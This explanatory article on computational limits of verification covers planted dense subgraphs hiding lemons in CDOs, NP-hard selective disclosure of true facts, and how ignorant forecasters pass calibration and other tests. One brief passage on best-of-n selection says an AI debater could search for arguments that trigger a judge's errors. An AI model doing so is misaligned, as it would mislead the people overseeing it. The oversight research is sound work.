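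A tranched CDO exposes the buyer to smaller losses because it keeps paying after defaults pass the threshold. It deducts the extra defaults one by one, so a lemon can never cost the buyer more than the asset was worth. In the same market, the lemon cost is 0.01n for a buyer with unlimited computing power, who can rule out tampering, and 0.1n for a buyer with limited computing power, who can't. Both are lower than n.

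A CDO-squared is a CDO whose assets are other CDOs. For these products Arora and colleagues use different proportions, such as M = N^0.8 and D = N^0.3. The seller sets the outer threshold halfway between the losses he expects from honest inner CDOs and those he expects from rigged ones. With so many inner CDOs, total losses are almost always close to their average, so an honest portfolio almost never crosses the threshold and a rigged one almost always does. The binary version pays either N/4 or nothing, so a limited buyer can lose nearly everything the product promised, whereas tranching again caps the loss.

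The size of these effects in a real market is less clear. Arora and colleagues write that most of them are already significant when the numbers are in the thousands, but constants matter at that size. In the example above, a loaded pool needed 60 lemons to fail half the time, not √D = 20. The limit on (md²/n)² then lets the seller hide only a ninth as many loaded pools as the formula assumes, which could eliminate the difference between 2n and 0.2n. The table is therefore more reliable for how costs grow with the market than for how much the buyers of 1,000 products would lose.

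### Buyers who expect a trap

*Complex Financial Products*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the research, describes two possible outcomes. Either sellers make excess profits from buyers they fool, or buyers know not to trust sellers. Arora and colleagues work out what this distrust costs an honest seller.

The calculation uses DeMarzo's model, in which a seller who wants cash values a dollar's worth of assets at 90 cents. The seller shows that his assets are good by keeping a share of the product, which a seller with worse assets would be less willing to do. The better his assets are compared with the worst that buyers think possible, the more he has to keep. If a tenth of the asset classes are lemons and he sells nothing, he loses 9 percent of what the portfolio would be worth without lemons. Selling the assets directly reduces the loss to 6.2 percent, and the best single CDO reduces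 it to 1 percent.

With many CDOs, the result depends on how much the buyers can compute. In an example from Arora and colleagues, unbounded buyers can narrow the products' value to between 75 and 76 percent of the lemon-free value, while limited buyers assume there is a trap and allow for anything from 60 to 80 percent. The seller then loses 2.3 percent with unbounded buyers and 8.5 percent with limited ones, which is almost as bad as not selling. By DeMarzo's formula, he sells about 88 percent of the products to unbounded buyers but about 6 percent to limited ones, so the market with limited buyers nearly closes even though nobody is deceived in equilibrium.

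An honest seller would like to prove that he has not loaded any pools with lemons. Publishing the pools does not help, because everyone in the model can already see them. An informer could expose a dishonest seller by listing the lemon classes and the loaded pools, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that no such list exists. Computer scientists doubt that there is one, for reasons related to the conjecture that NP differs from coNP, which implies that some claims that something does not exist have no short proof.

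The seller could let a trusted authority toss the coins that assign assets to pools, or sign a contract that fines him heavily if anyone ever finds a dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues see a problem with both. Real sellers must meet other constraints when they build pools, so a dense subgraph could arise without the seller's knowledge. A buyer who found it, through luck or a great deal of computing, could then collect the fine from an honest seller. Setting the fine equal to the price would not fix this, because someone who knew about the subgraph could wait to see how the assets performed before deciding whether to undo the sale.

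Reputation may protect buyers where proof cannot. In their 2010 slides *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora, Barak and colleagues concede that reputation can solve any lemon problem. They claim only that, without reputation, the problem appears in every equilibrium of a DeMarzo-type game. They also quote Alan Greenspan's 2008 admission that he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. However, buyers may never be able to recognise that a seller cheated them, which would make reputation less effective.

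### Looking for the trap after the losses

In the simplest version of the model, the buyer can detect the trap once every loan has either been repaid or defaulted. All 100 assets in a lemon class default, which would happen to a good class with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The buyer can therefore identify the lemon classes and check whether the seller clustered them. If honest products almost never fail, she can more easily find the trap by looking at the failed products, since nearly all of them belong to it.

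To stay hidden, the seller needs lemons that resemble good assets. Arora and colleagues suggest default rates between 20 and 80 percent for good asset classes and between 50 and 80 percent for lemon classes. The averages are 50 and 65 percent, a large enough gap for the seller to exploit, but half of the good classes have rates in the lemon range. He also needs a threshold low enough for a fixed share of honest products to fail, so that the ones he ruins do not stand out. A low threshold makes products more sensitive to lemons, however the lemons are placed, so even a buyer who could rule out tampering would face a higher lemon cost.

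The theorem behind this covers a slightly different graph, in which pool sizes vary and the seller adds the trap on top of the random pools. The extra lines make it easy to tell that a trap exists, but locating it is hard. Arora and colleagues prove that if locating the trap is hard before the outcomes are known, it stays hard afterwards. A buyer could therefore have good statistical grounds for suspicion and still be unable to say which products the seller had rigged. According to the slides, a "lemon law" for derivatives would not help, since the buyer could not prove her case in court.

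Arora and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, the theory is hard to test on historical data. If nobody can detect tampering, the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that it did not happen, and firms' derivative trades were not public in any case. In the best-known allegation from the period, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2010 that Goldman Sachs had worked with a short-seller to choose especially bad mortgages for a product called Abacus. Two banks that did not know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages lost almost $1 billion within months. That would be a case of ordinary private information, a problem that disclosure could have solved. It suggests that sellers may have a motive to rig their products, but not that any seller planted a dense subgraph.

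### How secure the assumption is

The planted subgraph assumption is more specialised than P ≠ NP, and Arora and colleagues say they state it in almost the strongest form that known algorithms allow. They can do this because they are not designing a cipher. A somewhat better algorithm would force the seller to use smaller traps, which would reduce the costs in the table but not necessarily eliminate them. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had already based a public-key cryptosystem partly on a related assumption, though with smaller planted graphs.

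Recent work supports this picture. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) finds that, when the planted subgraph is dense enough, there is a range in which an observer with unlimited computing power can detect it but no polynomial-time test can. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) finds a range in which locating a planted dense subgraph takes more than polynomial time. Both results assume that if low-degree polynomials in the graph's entries cannot solve a problem of this kind, no fast algorithm can. Many known algorithms are consistent with this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The 2026 result also does not cover the sparser range that the algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues addresses. Neither result proves hardness for the seller's graph, which has two unequal sides and fixed pool sizes.

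AI systems have recently overturned a well-known assumption about computational hardness. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the standard logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Several lower bounds for finding cliques, groups in which everyone is connected to everyone else, relied on that hypothesis and are no longer supported. The planted subgraph assumption does not depend on these bounds, which concern the worst case. The new 3-SAT algorithm also still takes much longer than polynomial time. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists no theoretical computer science result released by 7 October 2026 with planted subgraphs in its title, though this is only weak evidence that the assumption is safe.

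### Products that are harder to rig

If buyers cannot find a trap in an arbitrary product, designers can look for products in which a trap would be useless or easy to see. The binary CDO is vulnerable because it counts defaults, and a small multiple of √D lemons is enough to shift the count. Arora and colleagues propose replacing the count with a tree of majorities. The product groups its assets in threes and records the majority outcome in each group. It then groups those results in the same way, repeating until a single outcome decides whether it pays.

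Suppose a seller secretly includes 486 lemons among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 assets that otherwise each default half the time. If the product fails when a simple majority of assets default, the lemons raise its chance of failure from 50 to about 98 percent. With the tree, they raise it to at most 74 percent, wherever the seller puts them. To guarantee failure, the seller has to control two of the three branches at each of the ten levels, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lemons. A trap that shifts the payout substantially therefore has to be denser, which makes it easier to detect. Arora and colleagues call the design very preliminary, and it does not yet account for correlated assets or the timing of defaults.

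*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) keeps ordinary CDOs but does not let the seller choose the graph linking assets to products. A regulator, or a seller who wants to attract buyers, fixes in advance which numbered slots go into which product. The seller can still put bad assets in any slots. Testing an arbitrary graph for dense subgraphs seems to be hard, but mathematicians know how to construct graphs that provably have none, so the buyer only has to check that the seller used the prescribed graph.

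Zuckerman uses expander graphs, in which any small set of assets connects to almost as many different products as possible. Suppose each asset appears in 100 products, and any 20 assets together reach at least 1,900 different products out of a possible 2,000. Then at least 1,800 products contain exactly one of the 20, because at most 100 connections are repeats and each repeat adds at most one product to those containing several. So wherever the seller puts 20 lemons, most of the products they reach contain only one. In general, suppose each asset appears in d products, and every set of up to ℓ assets reaches at least (d − Δ) different products per asset. Zuckerman proves that moving ℓ lemons around changes the total value of any tranche by at most 2Δ/d of the value the lemons take from all the products combined. In the example, d = 100 and Δ = 5, so the limit is a tenth.

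The proof covers cases where lemons are worth something and where assets rise and fall together with the economy. It also gives certainty, unlike simpler schemes. If the seller had to derive the pools from a cryptographic hash of the current time, he could try different times, or different ways of numbering his assets, until he found a profitable arrangement. He could not do that with the digits of π, but nobody has proved that those digits spread lemons well.

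Zuckerman's design removes only the cost of dishonest placement, so buyers still bear whatever the lemons would cost if the seller scattered them at random. It also works only when lemons are few, because the number of lemons times the number of products each one appears in must be smaller than the total number of products. In the market with 1,000 products and 100 assets per class, treating each class as one asset, the guarantee could cover at most nine lemon classes, while the crude trap used 80. Zuckerman leaves open whether other graphs could protect such dense markets and whether a similar design would work for CDO-squared.

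## Searching for the most persuasive selection of true facts

Zuckerman's design protects buyers by taking a choice away from the seller, but most persuaders keep such choices. A lawyer decides which witnesses to call, and a lobbyist decides which studies to cite. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers a sender who has a collection of true facts and chooses which to report, without planting anything or lying. More computing power lets the sender compare more selections and find a more persuasive one.

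### A prosecutor with four statements

The prosecutor in the courtroom example could not suppress a result. Suppose now that he can. The judge begins with 26 equally likely possibilities. In 4 of them the defendant is guilty, having entered the building by a different route in each. Four other suspects, A to D, account for 5 possibilities each, and an unknown stranger accounts for the last 2. The prosecutor has four true witness statements. Each rules out a different one of the defendant's routes, but it also clears other suspects:

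- statement 1 clears A and B,
- statement 2 clears B and C,
- statement 3 clears C and D,
- statement 4 clears D.

| Statements reported | Possibilities left with the defendant guilty | Possibilities left with him innocent | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 22 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.22 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0 | 2 | 0 |

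The judge convicts if her probability of guilt reaches 0.5, and of the 16 possible selections, only the pair of statements 1 and 3 raises it that far. All four statements together prove that the stranger did it. The judge's arithmetic is correct, but she is misled because she treats the two statements as if nobody had chosen them.

The prosecutor could easily miss this selection. Statements 1, 2 and 3 are equally persuasive on their own, so he might start with statement 2, but no selection that includes it gets him above 0.33. The value of a statement depends on which others go with it, and Wojtowicz sees this interaction as the source of the difficulty.

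In the general problem, there is a list of possible worlds with probabilities π. The claim E is the set of worlds in which it is true, and each fact is the set of worlds compatible with it. If the sender reports a selection R, the receiver's belief in the claim becomes

π(E | R) = π(E ∩ ⋂R) / π(⋂R),

where ⋂R is the set of worlds compatible with every reported fact. The question is whether some selection raises this to a threshold p. Anyone can check a proposed selection by going through the list of worlds once. Trying every selection is another matter, since 300 facts allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them.

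The check is quick only because the problem lists every world, and a realistic list could be far too long to go through.

### Proving that the search is hard

Wojtowicz's theorem is that this problem is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and is also NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The theorem is true, but Grastien (2025) points out in *Complexity Results of Persuasion* that the proof in the published conference paper is wrong. The proof relies on cases with p = 1, where the receiver has to become certain of the claim, and those cases are easy. Reporting another fact can only rule out more worlds, never the true one. If any selection rules out every world in which the claim is false, reporting every fact does too, so the sender only has to check that one selection. The mistake was to confuse sets that have no element common to all of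 them with sets of which no two overlap.

Grastien gives a corrected proof. A shorter one starts from set cover, a standard NP-complete problem: given m sets and a number k, do some k of the sets together contain every element? To turn this into a persuasion problem with p = ½, create the following worlds, whose weights become probabilities after division by their total:

- for each set, a world of weight 1 in which the claim is true,
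- for each element, a world of weight m + 1 in which it is false,
- one more world, of weight m − k, in which it is false.

Fact i rules out the favourable world for set i and the contrary worlds for all the elements in set i. No fact rules out the last world.

Suppose the sender reports r facts, and the corresponding sets leave u elements uncovered. The favourable worlds that survive weigh m − r, and the contrary ones weigh (m − k) + (m + 1)u. The receiver's belief reaches one half exactly when

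m − r ≥ (m − k) + (m + 1)u.

A single uncovered element makes the right side larger than m, so the sender has to cover every element. Then u = 0, and the condition becomes r ≤ k. The sender can therefore reach the threshold exactly when k of the m sets cover every element. An algorithm that solved every persuasion problem quickly would therefore also solve set cover quickly. The prosecutor's problem is an example with m = 4 and k = 2.

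In these cases a persuasive selection exists only if the claim is false, but the problem is still hard without that restriction. We can add two worlds of equal weight, one favourable and one contrary, that no fact rules out. They add the same amount to both sides of the inequality, so the same selections persuade, but now even the full set of facts doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

### When the receiver already has the facts

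Wojtowicz suggests that the gap between finding and checking helps explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the relevant information is public. The theorem does not establish this, because a receiver who can work out what two statements imply can also work out what all four imply, without any search. If the judge had all four, she would acquit. The theorem better supports another of Wojtowicz's suggestions, that persuasion takes so much skilled labour in fields such as litigation because good selections are hard to find.

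*Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) offers a better explanation of how public facts can persuade. In its opening example, Ann thinks that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between two democracies. She suggests the War of 1812 between England and the United States, and he asks her to leave out colonial wars. She then concedes that Russia may be less dangerous than she thought. Bob has told her no new facts, since she already knew about the wars, but she had sorted them by date and place, never by type of government. Bob's question could not have changed the mind of a perfect Bayesian, who would already have taken into account how rarely democracies fight each other.

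To show why people miss such patterns, Aragones and colleagues model a person's knowledge as a table, with a row for each case and a column for each attribute. She wants a few columns that together predict another column well, as an economist might when looking for the causes of growth. Linear regression measures the fit by R², the share of the variation that the chosen columns account for. Aragones and colleagues prove that, for any positive R², deciding whether some set of k columns reaches it is NP-complete. There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 13 columns out of 100, and trying them all would take more than 22 years at 10 million regressions a second. If somebody names 13 columns, she can check them with one regression.

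Here the search is hard for the receiver too, because she wants a simple rule, not just the probability of one claim given everything she knows. So two people with the same facts can disagree because they have noticed different patterns. Someone who tries to improve her rule by swapping one or two columns at a time can also get stuck with a poor rule.

A sender can help such a receiver by pointing out a pattern she missed, but he can also mislead her. Aragones and colleagues note that a pattern in a person's knowledge may be a coincidence. With data on 30 countries, 13 columns of random noise account for an average of 13/29, or 45 percent, of the variation in growth. The best 13 of 100 such columns account for much more. The receiver can confirm this share, the R², herself, but she cannot learn from it how many combinations the sender tried.

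### What more search buys

Suppose a sender generates n selections at random and reports the most persuasive. If persuasiveness follows a normal distribution, the reported selection is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for n = 16, 2.5 for n = 100, 3.9 for n = 10,000 and 4.9 for n = 1,000,000. The average advantage never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so returns diminish quickly. Going from 100 selections to 10,000 adds about 1.3 standard deviations, and going from 10,000 to a million adds about 1.0. Experimenters use the same method when they sample several arguments from an AI debater and keep the one a judge finds most convincing. A debater could also use it to search for arguments that trigger a judge's errors.

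These figures understate what a sender can do if he understands how the facts combine. Suppose he has 300 facts that bear on the claim independently. Each multiplies the odds by some factor, so the logarithms of the factors add up. If those logarithms follow a standard normal distribution, the best of 10,000 random selections is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average selection. The selection containing every fact that favours the claim is about 13.8 above it, and he can find it in one pass through the list. The returns from trying more random selections also diminish more slowly if very persuasive selections are more common than a normal distribution implies.

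A small search can be enough to mislead someone. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests on treatments that do nothing, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, gets at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. He can publish only that test and report every number in it accurately. A reader can correct for this only if she knows how many tests he ran. For 20 tests, she could require a significance level of 0.25 percent for each, which would bring the chance of at least one false positive back to about 5 percent.

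### Receivers who notice what is missing

One objection is that a sensible receiver draws conclusions from what the sender leaves out. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods, which runs from 1 to 10, and buyers at first take silence to mean average quality, 5.5. Every seller with a 6 or better then offers proof. The silent sellers now average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 offer proof too, and this continues until every seller but the worst has a reason to offer proof. Economists call this unravelling.

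*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) finds that a decision maker may not need competing sources if she reasons strategically and knows the relevant variables and what the parties want. If she is unsophisticated or ill-informed, competition is not generally enough, though she needs less knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the courtroom example, a judge who knew there were four witnesses would ask about the missing two, and a defence lawyer could call them.

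Unravelling stops when the sender has a good excuse for leaving facts out. An employer may ask for no more than three letters of recommendation, and an advertisement has room for only a few claims. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) studies a seller who can show a buyer only one of a product's two attributes. It mentions ski resorts that use Facebook to advertise family activities to parents and parties to younger users.

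Suppose a product has two attributes, and the buyer values each at some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. The seller shows her the better one. If she sees 0.8 and does not suspect selection, she assumes 0.5 for the other and values the product at 1.3. A wary buyer knows that the other is at most 0.8, so she assumes 0.4 and values the product at 1.2. On average, the unwary buyer overestimates the product's value by about 0.17, while the wary buyer estimates it correctly.

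The wary buyer can benefit from the selection. If her alternative is worth 1, she gains 0.148 per offer on average, compared with 0.125 if the seller had shown an attribute at random. She learns more from the better attribute because she knows the other can't be higher. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that wary receivers benefit for a broad set of distributions. In this example, the unwary buyer gains 0.125, the same as with random disclosure. Her biased beliefs lead her to accept some bad offers, but she also rejects fewer good ones.

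Sorensen (2017) models selection as reporting the best of k independent draws to a rational evaluator who knows the report was selected this way. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, find that when the noise is normal, the highest values from a larger sample are more informative than the same number of random ones. For example, suppose the sender reports the highest of 100 measurements, each with a standard error of 1. A receiver who knows this subtracts 2.5, the average error of the highest measurement, and is left with an error whose standard deviation is only about 0.43. For some other distributions, selection always harms the receiver.

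All this depends on how well the receiver knows the extent of the search, and she may not know the sender's computing power. If she allows for 100 tries, she overestimates by about 1.3 standard deviations when he made 10,000, and underestimates by about 2.5 when he reported his only measurement. The exact correction can also be hard to compute. To learn what a missing fact implies, she may have to work out what the sender would have selected in each possible world, which means solving his search problem many times. She could instead assume the worst about every omission, but that would be unfair to a sender who ran out of space.

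*Persuasion Bias in Science* experimentally tests an earlier version of Di Tillio and colleagues' model. Participants playing researchers selected their samples much as the theory predicts, while those playing evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, which suggests that real receivers do not discount the evidence enough to remove the sender's advantage.

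### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often a fast method would fail on realistic problems. Wojtowicz acknowledges that some persuasion is easy. For example, if each fact is a draw from a normal distribution and the sender wants the mean to look high, the sender can report the highest draws.

Aragones and colleagues overstate their answer to a similar objection when they claim that NP-complete problems tend to be hard on average too, under any reasonable assumption about the inputs. For example, deciding whether a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start is NP-complete, yet fast algorithms find such a route in almost every large network whose links are chosen by coin tosses. None of this settles how hard it is to find the best selection from a real case file, where facts interact, but not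 in the contrived way that the set-cover proof requires.

A sender may also do well without finding the best selection. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) covers a problem in which the available evidence limits the signals a sender can use. In one version, finding his best scheme is NP-hard, but for any fixed ε a polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the best payoff. Setting ε = 0.1 guarantees him about 91 percent of that payoff, although the running time rises steeply as ε shrinks. Dughmi and Xu show that in the standard persuasion model, a sender who can draw samples of the possible states can get within ε of his best payoff in polynomial time, as long as the receiver will follow advice that may leave her up to ε worse off than her best choice.

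In other models, the sender can efficiently compute even the exact optimum. In *Selected Facts*, Antic and Chakraborty (2024) study a sender who must give a receiver facts to persuade her to accept or reject a proposal. His best strategy corresponds to a maximum-weight matching, a way of pairing items that standard algorithms find in polynomial time. Antic and Chakraborty also identify when a receiver who can decide in advance which facts are admissible would take away the sender's freedom to select facts, and when she would let him keep it.

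If the search turns out to be easy in practice, that weakens the explanation of why persuasion takes so much effort, but it makes the sender more dangerous. A fast algorithm would help a prosecutor choose among witness statements, but it would not help a judge who had never seen the statements the prosecutor left out. By contrast, a seller who hides a dense subgraph in his products has to worry about fast algorithms, because a buyer could use one to find it.

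## Passing a forecasting test without knowledge

A receiver who cannot check a sender's claims one at a time may still be able to judge him by his record. Probability forecasts need to be judged this way because a single outcome rarely refutes one. If a forecaster gives rain a 25 percent chance and it rains, he may still have been right. The receiver therefore acts as a tester, comparing many forecasts with what happened to decide whether the forecaster knows anything. The forecaster, who may know nothing about the weather, knows how she will test him.

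### Calibration

The best-known test checks calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when he says 30 percent, and likewise for every other number he uses. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure this with the score

C = Σ (n(p)/t) · (ρ(p) − p)²,

where the sum runs over the forecasts p, t is the number of days, n(p) is the number of days with forecast p, and ρ(p) is the share of those days on which it rained. A perfectly calibrated record scores 0. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave 65 percent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time. A record made up of such forecasts would score 0.25.

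A forecaster can be calibrated and know very little. Suppose it rains every second day. Someone who always says 50 percent gets a perfect calibration score of 0. Someone who says 10 percent before each dry day and 90 percent before each wet one gets a worse score, 0.01, although these forecasts are much more useful. The Brier score, the average squared error, ranks the two correctly, at 0.25 and 0.01. It is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecasts sort wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise by the Brier score for this reason. But the tester cannot set a pass mark without knowing how predictable the weather is. If rain were a coin toss, a forecaster who knew that would also score 0.25.

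Some tests are easy to pass without knowing anything about the weather. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes one that compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. The forecaster tracks the sum of his forecasts minus the number of rainy days so far. He says 50 percent on the first day. After that, he says 100 percent when the difference is below zero and 0 percent when it is above. The difference is then ½ or −½ after every day, so after 1,000 days the average forecast is within 0.0005 of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather.

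Calibration is harder to fake, because a forecaster who follows a fixed rule can fail badly. An opponent, whom theorists call Nature, could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 0.5, and the calibration score would be at least 0.25. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that the forecaster can avoid this by randomising. Nature must then choose the weather without knowing which forecast he will draw, and he can randomise so that, for any sequence of wet and dry days, he is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run.

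These forecasts mislead the tester about what the forecaster knows, but they still limit her regret. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that if she acts on calibrated forecasts, then over the days with any given forecast, no other single action would have served her noticeably better on average. She still misses the benefit of real expertise. If it rains every second day and the forecast is always 50 percent, she carries an umbrella either every day or never, rather than only on the rainy days.

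### Sandroni's theorem

A more sophisticated test does not solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes. The only requirement is that someone who reports the true probability each day, given the weather so far, passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process governs the weather. Sandroni proved that for every such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε by randomising their forecasts, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

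The proof treats the test as a game that the forecaster wins by passing and Nature wins by failing him. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first. Even if the strategy were a lottery over processes, such as a coin toss between a wet climate and a dry one, it would itself be a process, with a definite probability for every sequence of days. The forecaster could therefore calculate the true daily probabilities and report them, which would let him pass with probability at least 1 − ε.

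Nature therefore has no strategy that defeats a forecaster who knows that strategy. By the minimax theorem, a player in a zero-sum game of this kind can guarantee as much by committing to a randomised strategy first as by replying to the opponent's. So a single lottery over forecasts works whatever Nature does. Keeping the test secret does not help the tester either. As Foster and Vohra explain in their survey, a random choice among tests that pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is itself such a test.

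A tester who takes a pass as proof of knowledge is mistaken. If she knows the theorem, she will ignore the result, so a real expert cannot use the test to prove his knowledge.

But passing the test does not always benefit the expert. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) compares how much informed and uninformed experts can gain by influencing a decision maker when they must pass a calibration test. Suppose that in the courtroom example the truth about each defendant eventually comes out. A prosecutor who knows it in advance can forecast a 50 percent chance of guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and 0 for the rest. He is perfectly calibrated and gets his 60 convictions. An ignorant prosecutor can stay calibrated only by forecasting about 30 percent nearly every time, so the judge acquits everyone.

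### What it costs to fake knowledge

Sandroni's proof shows that the forecaster's lottery exists, but not that anyone could compute it. Even with only 10 days and 11 permitted forecasts, there are 11¹⁰²³, or about 10¹⁰⁶⁵, fixed rules for the forecaster to randomise over. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, note that polynomial-time algorithms can pass calibration tests without knowledge. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that for some other tests no polynomial-time algorithm can do this if certain problems are computationally hard.

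Fortnow and Vohra begin with a tester who has somewhat more computing time than the forecaster. She runs his program and, for each day, writes down an outcome to which it gives a probability of at most one half. After n days, the program has given the resulting sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Her test fails a forecaster only if exactly this sequence occurs and he gave it a probability below ε. With ε = 0.01, seven days are enough to ensure that the original forecaster fails if the sequence occurs, since 2⁻⁷ is 1/128. A truthful forecaster has less than an ε chance of failing, because he fails only if the sequence occurs when its true probability is below ε. They extend the method to all forecasters within a given time limit, but it does not help a tester who faces a sender with more computing power than she has.

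Their factoring test needs much less from her. She reads the record of wet and dry days as a string of bits that encodes a number m, followed by what may be a list of its prime factors. The test then works as follows:

- If the later bits are not the correct factorisation of m, the forecaster passes.
- If they are, she multiplies his daily forecasts together to find the probability he gave those bits once m was known. He passes if it is at least ε.

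Checking a factorisation takes polynomial time. Fortnow and Vohra pad the record so that the whole test runs in time proportional to the record's length.

Suppose the record begins with 39888977, and the next 26 bits are its factors, 7019 and 5683, in binary. A forecaster who said 50 percent every day gave those bits a probability of 2⁻²⁶, or about 1 in 67 million, so he fails. Someone who can factor always passes, even if he knows nothing about the process that produced the record. Once he sees m, he factors it and predicts the bits of its factors with certainty. If those bits appear, he passes because he gave them probability 1, and if any others appear, he passes anyway.

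A truthful forecaster passes without having to factor anything, provided he knows the true probabilities. Let pₘ be the probability that the record begins with m, and qₘ the probability that the correct factors then follow. He can fail only for numbers with qₘ < ε, and only if the factors do follow, so his chance of failing is

Σ pₘqₘ < ε Σ pₘ ≤ ε,

where the first two sums cover the numbers with qₘ < ε. If Nature tosses coins after announcing 39888977, for example, he says 50 percent each day and fails only if the coins happen to spell out the factors.

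An ignorant forecaster's program can pass on every record only if it can be used to factor. For any m, the program must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε, in case Nature writes them down. Anyone who wants to factor m can therefore feed it to the program, draw the next bit at random according to the forecast, feed that bit back, and continue. Each run produces the factors with probability at least ε, and the result can be checked by multiplication. With ε = 0.01, about 460 runs give a 99 percent chance of success.

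Fortnow and Vohra's last test replaces the factorisation with the record of an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover answers a weak verifier's random questions. A forecaster fails if the answers would convince the verifier and he had considered the questions and answers unlikely. To pass without knowledge, he must be able to produce convincing answers himself, which would let him solve every problem in PSPACE, such as deciding who can force a win at Hex. A truthful forecaster rarely fails, because for nearly all questions only one set of answers is convincing, and he will rarely see it if its true probability is low. This test can also run in time proportional to the length of the record.

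Knowing something can take far less computation than convincingly pretending to know it. Suppose Nature picks two large random primes and publishes their product, followed by the primes. Someone who saw them picked can forecast every bit without any arithmetic, while an ignorant forecaster has to factor the product to forecast the primes. A tester who can do little more than multiply can then tell the two apart, unless the ignorant forecaster has so much more computing power than she does that he can factor it. Foster and Vohra therefore advise scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

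The factoring test is still a poor way to find a good weather forecaster. Real weather almost never encodes a factorisation, so nearly every forecaster would pass. The proof guarantees only that an efficient ignorant forecaster fails on some process, which may not be the one he faces. Fortnow and Vohra suggested in 2006 that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting. That goes too far, because the calibration tests people use can be faked with little computation. In the published version, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) conclude more cautiously that an efficient forecaster cannot always fool their test independently of nature.

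The test can also fail a real expert. Someone who knows exactly how Nature picks its primes, but has not seen them, cannot work out the true probabilities from the product, so he fails just as an ignorant forecaster does. The guarantee that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will pass therefore helps only experts who can compute them.

### Completeness and soundness for forecasters

Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, take two requirements for a forecasting test from cryptography. A test is complete if a forecaster who knows Nature's distribution passes with high probability, and sound if an uninformed one passes only with small probability. The paper studies several versions of each requirement, with both positive and negative results. Its main theorem, for the most basic version, is that if Nature runs in polynomial time, a completely uninformed polynomial-time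 forecaster can pass any complete polynomial-time test with high probability.

This seems to contradict the example with random primes, in which Nature only has to multiply. If factoring is hard, both results can hold only if the theorem's definitions exclude that example. They would exclude it if, for instance, Nature had to compute each day's probabilities from the public record alone. Nature could not remember the primes, so it would have to factor the product. Under that definition, a complete polynomial-time test could expose an efficient charlatan only if Nature kept a secret or needed more than polynomial time. If Nature does neither, a forecaster may pass every feasible test without knowing how the outcomes arise. A related standard, outcome indistinguishability, requires only that no efficient test can tell predicted outcomes from real ones, and it reappears in some rules for debate.

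The tester must also be able to recognise a refutation. In *Tractable Falsifiability* (2015), Gradwohl and Shmaya propose that a theory should count as falsifiable only if, whenever an observation contradicts it, there is a short proof of the contradiction. By this standard, the theory that a social network contains no group of 300 mutual friends is falsifiable, since a list of the group's members would refute it. The theory that the network does contain such a group may not be, because there may be no short proof that the group doesn't exist. A tester who sees the whole network might therefore be unable to recognise that a sender who asserts this theory is wrong. The factoring test avoids this problem because the record already contains the factors that expose an ignorant forecaster.

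### Asking for more than tomorrow's forecast

Most forecasters announce one probability at a time. A tester could instead demand a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. For 30 days of wet or dry weather, that means 2³⁰ − 1 forecasts, or about a billion, though the forecaster could submit a program that generates them. The tester can then use predictions about events that never happened, such as what the forecaster would have said on Wednesday if Tuesday had been dry. Two forecasters who have made the same forecasts so far may have very different theories, and the tester can treat them differently.

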